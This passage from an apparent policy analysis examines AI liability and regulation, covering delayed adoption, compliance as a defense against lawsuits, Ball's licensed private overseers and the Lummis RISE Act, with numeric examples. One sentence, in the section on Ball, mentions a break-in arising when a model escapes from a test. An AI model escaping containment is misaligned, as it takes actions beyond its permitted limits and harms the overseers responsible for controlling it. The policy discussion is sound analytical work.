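The recommendation also depends on whose beliefs are correct. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer in the example is right about the 1% chance, society loses $80 million of expected benefit when the system is withdrawn. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton disagree about the risks at least this sharply, and the model gives no way to decide which of them a regulator should believe.

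In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well when developers know much more than regulators, both broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. They also report that Gans (2025) found that taxes charged in advance could achieve the best outcome in a model without hidden differences in beliefs. Regulatory approval looks better when disagreement is large or harm is hard to trace. Those conditions fit the feared AI catastrophes better than they fit most injuries from chatbots.

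### Waiting until more is known

A society could also wait before adopting a new technology. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an AI technology that might cause a disaster. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarize the model, society learns about the danger over time whether or not it uses the technology, so it has a reason to delay. Joshua Gans instead assumes that society learns from using AI, and concludes that faster adoption may be better, especially if society can reverse it.

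Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for ten years. It has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case adopting it would cause $400 billion of irreversible harm. If society waits a year, it learns the truth and adopts the technology only if it is safe, but it loses the first year's benefits. The table compares the expected value of adopting now and waiting under different assumptions:

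| Assumption | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible, and society learns without using the technology | $80 billion | $85.5 billion |
| Harm is irreversible, and society learns only by using it | $80 billion | $70 billion |
| Society can withdraw a dangerous technology after $40 billion of harm | $93.5 billion | $85.5 billion |

Waiting is better only in the first row. If society learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same danger a year later and has lost $10 billion.

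Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the technology would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 people a year, and each life is valued at $5 million. That adds $10 billion a year, which doubles the benefits to $20 billion. Adopting now is then worth $180 billion and waiting $171 billion, even under the assumptions of the first row. But the better choice still depends on the size of the risk, so a general preference for speed or caution can't replace an estimate of it. If the chance of danger were 10% instead of 5%, waiting would again be better, at $162 billion against $160 billion.

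Developers can learn much of what they need to know about AI by testing models, which takes time but doesn't require millions of users. This favors a position between the two assumptions, in which developers study a new model intensively before releasing it widely. The case for delay is weaker if nobody uses the extra months for research.

### What obeying the rules should do to a lawsuit

If developers face both regulation and lawsuits, courts must decide how to treat a developer that followed the rules but still harmed someone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argue that the answer depends on how much the activity benefits society. In their model, society gains more from a firm's product than the firm does, the government can't subsidize the firm, and both courts and regulators make mistakes.

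Suppose a medical model is worth $20 million to society before any harm, but would earn its developer only $3 million. It has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, so its expected harm is $10 million and society would gain $10 million on balance from its release. The only further precaution would cost $5 million and do no good. If an accident happened, there is a 40% chance that a court would mistakenly blame the developer for leaving out this precaution. The developer therefore expects to pay $4 million, which is more than it would earn, and abandons the model. If a regulator could certify that the precaution was unnecessary, and the certificate prevented lawsuits, the developer would release the model.

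The regulator will sometimes certify a model that did need the precaution. If that model's expected harm is $15 million, society still gains from its release, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer would keep the full protection. If the expected harm is $30 million, they would let victims sue for reduced damages, which would discourage firms from releasing some of the dangerous models. They suggest full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines, but not airplanes. By the same reasoning, it might suit a useful medical chatbot but not a model whose possible catastrophes outweigh its benefits. Their analysis assumes that firms can pay the damages, so it doesn't fully cover catastrophes.

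Even within medicine, US law treats federal approval as a bar to some tort claims but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of a medical device blocked patients' tort claims against its maker. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had approved.

An AI law could use any of these rules:

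| Legal rule | What the developer gives | What it gains | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is a full defense | Meets the safety rules | Protection from lawsuits over the risks they cover | Developers ignore dangers that the rules missed |
| Compliance lowers damages | Meets the safety rules | A smaller bill after an accident | Lawmakers choose the wrong reduction |
| Compliance creates a presumption of care | Meets the safety rules | Victory unless the victim proves it was careless | Victims can't get the evidence they need |
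| Compliance is only evidence of care | Meets the safety rules | A better argument before a jury | The verdict stays hard to predict |
| Breach proves negligence | Gives up the argument that its conduct was careful anyway | A clearer idea of the least that courts expect | A technical violation counts as carelessness |

If complying with safety rules fully protects firms from liability, lawmakers should set those rules higher. In models that combine liability with regulation, a low minimum is enough because liability leads many firms to exceed it. A full defense removes that incentive, so in Shavell's example the standard would have to rise from $70 back to $86.12. A law that gave AI developers full protection for following a modest rule would require little of them and remove liability as a reason to do more.

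Shavell observed that obeying regulations generally doesn't protect a firm from lawsuits. Many US courts also treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of negligence, if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. Together, these rules suit regulations that set a low minimum standard, because a firm that falls below it is careless, and one that meets it may still not be careful enough. The victim would still have to prove that the violation caused the harm, which is usually easier if the developer left out a required safeguard than if it reported an earlier incident two days late.

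Treating a breach as proof of negligence could backfire under laws like California's SB 53, which fine developers for breaking their own published safety plans and so already encourage them to keep those plans vague. If breaking a plan also proved negligence in a lawsuit over hundreds of millions of dollars, developers would promise even less. Breach works better as proof of negligence when the government writes the rule rather than the developer.

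### Ball's private overseers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private overseers, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose an overseer, meet its standards and submit to an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the overseer could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards.

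Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to telephones and electricity, whose providers rarely owe damages when customers misuse the service. He also imagines a world of apes where someone sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the apes did afterwards, nobody would sell the water for long. Ball thinks courts would struggle to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen, because people use intelligence for almost everything.

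One weakness of the comparison is that an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and monitor conversations for signs of danger, whereas a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one. Ball expects the overseers to demand such safeguards. Unless a developer's conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness, victims could no longer argue in court that it should have done more, so they would depend on the overseers' standards.

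If OpenAI had joined such a scheme, Vandana Joshi's tort claims over the Florida shooting would probably fail unless she could prove gross negligence or worse, and the gunman is unlikely to be able to compensate her. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in, because Ball would keep developers liable for their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from a test.

The most obvious danger is that overseers will compete for customers by being lenient. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent overseer's license, which would remove the protection from every developer that overseer had certified. For example, a strict overseer might cost a developer $50 million a year and a lenient one $10 million. If losing the protection would cost the developer $1 billion, the developer will choose the lenient overseer unless the yearly chance of revocation is above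 4%.

The commission might hesitate to revoke an overseer's license. If that overseer had certified most of the leading developers, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But if developers expect the commission to act only after a disaster, a lenient overseer could attract customers for years. A power to fine an overseer, or to make it tighten one weak standard, would be easier to use.

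Overseers would also need experts from the companies they inspect. Ball suggests making staff sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off overseers' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on the staff.

Another gap in a voluntary scheme is that the companies liability fails to deter would have the least reason to join. Protection from lawsuits is worth a lot to a company with billions of dollars to lose, but very little to a startup with $20 million. Ball designed the scheme for frontier developers, most of which have plenty to lose, but even they gain little from protection against damages too large for them to pay.

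Ball offers weaker versions of the protection. It could apply only to incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection could end. The presumption could also replace full protection for every claim, though Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join. Under these versions, liability would still give developers some reason to take more care than the overseer's standard requires, as recommended in the joint-use models.

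### The Lummis bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in June 2025 that would require less of developers in exchange for legal protection. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect them from civil liability for errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their AI systems at work. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to pair such protection with a duty to disclose. The bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

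A developer would have to publish a description of its model and a specification of how the model should behave, and explain the model's limits to the professionals who use it. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant way the model fails. Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud would void the protection.

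In her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". Professionals would keep their duty to check an AI system's output. If a doctor relied on a wrong dose from a chatbot, the patient could still sue the doctor. The doctor often has insurance and is usually easier to identify than the engineer who made the mistake.

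The bill could work well for errors that a competent professional can catch. Doctors who remain liable have a reason to buy the more accurate system, and the disclosures would help them choose. It would work badly for errors only the developer can find or fix. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 50,000 consultations, a single doctor might never see it, while the developer could find it by searching millions of records. A patient harmed by that answer might recover no damages, because the doctor had checked it as carefully as any doctor would.

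Disclosing a flaw also doesn't oblige a developer to repair it. Suppose a $2 million repair would prevent $5 million of harm to patients. A developer that knew about the flaw and didn't repair it would risk paying for that harm under ordinary negligence law, but under the RISE Act it might keep its protection by publishing a warning, unless a court considered its inaction reckless. As in the backfiring model, placing the duty on whoever uses an AI system can lead its developer to spend less on safety. Requiring developers to disclose serious known flaws and fix them within a set time would remove much of this weakness.
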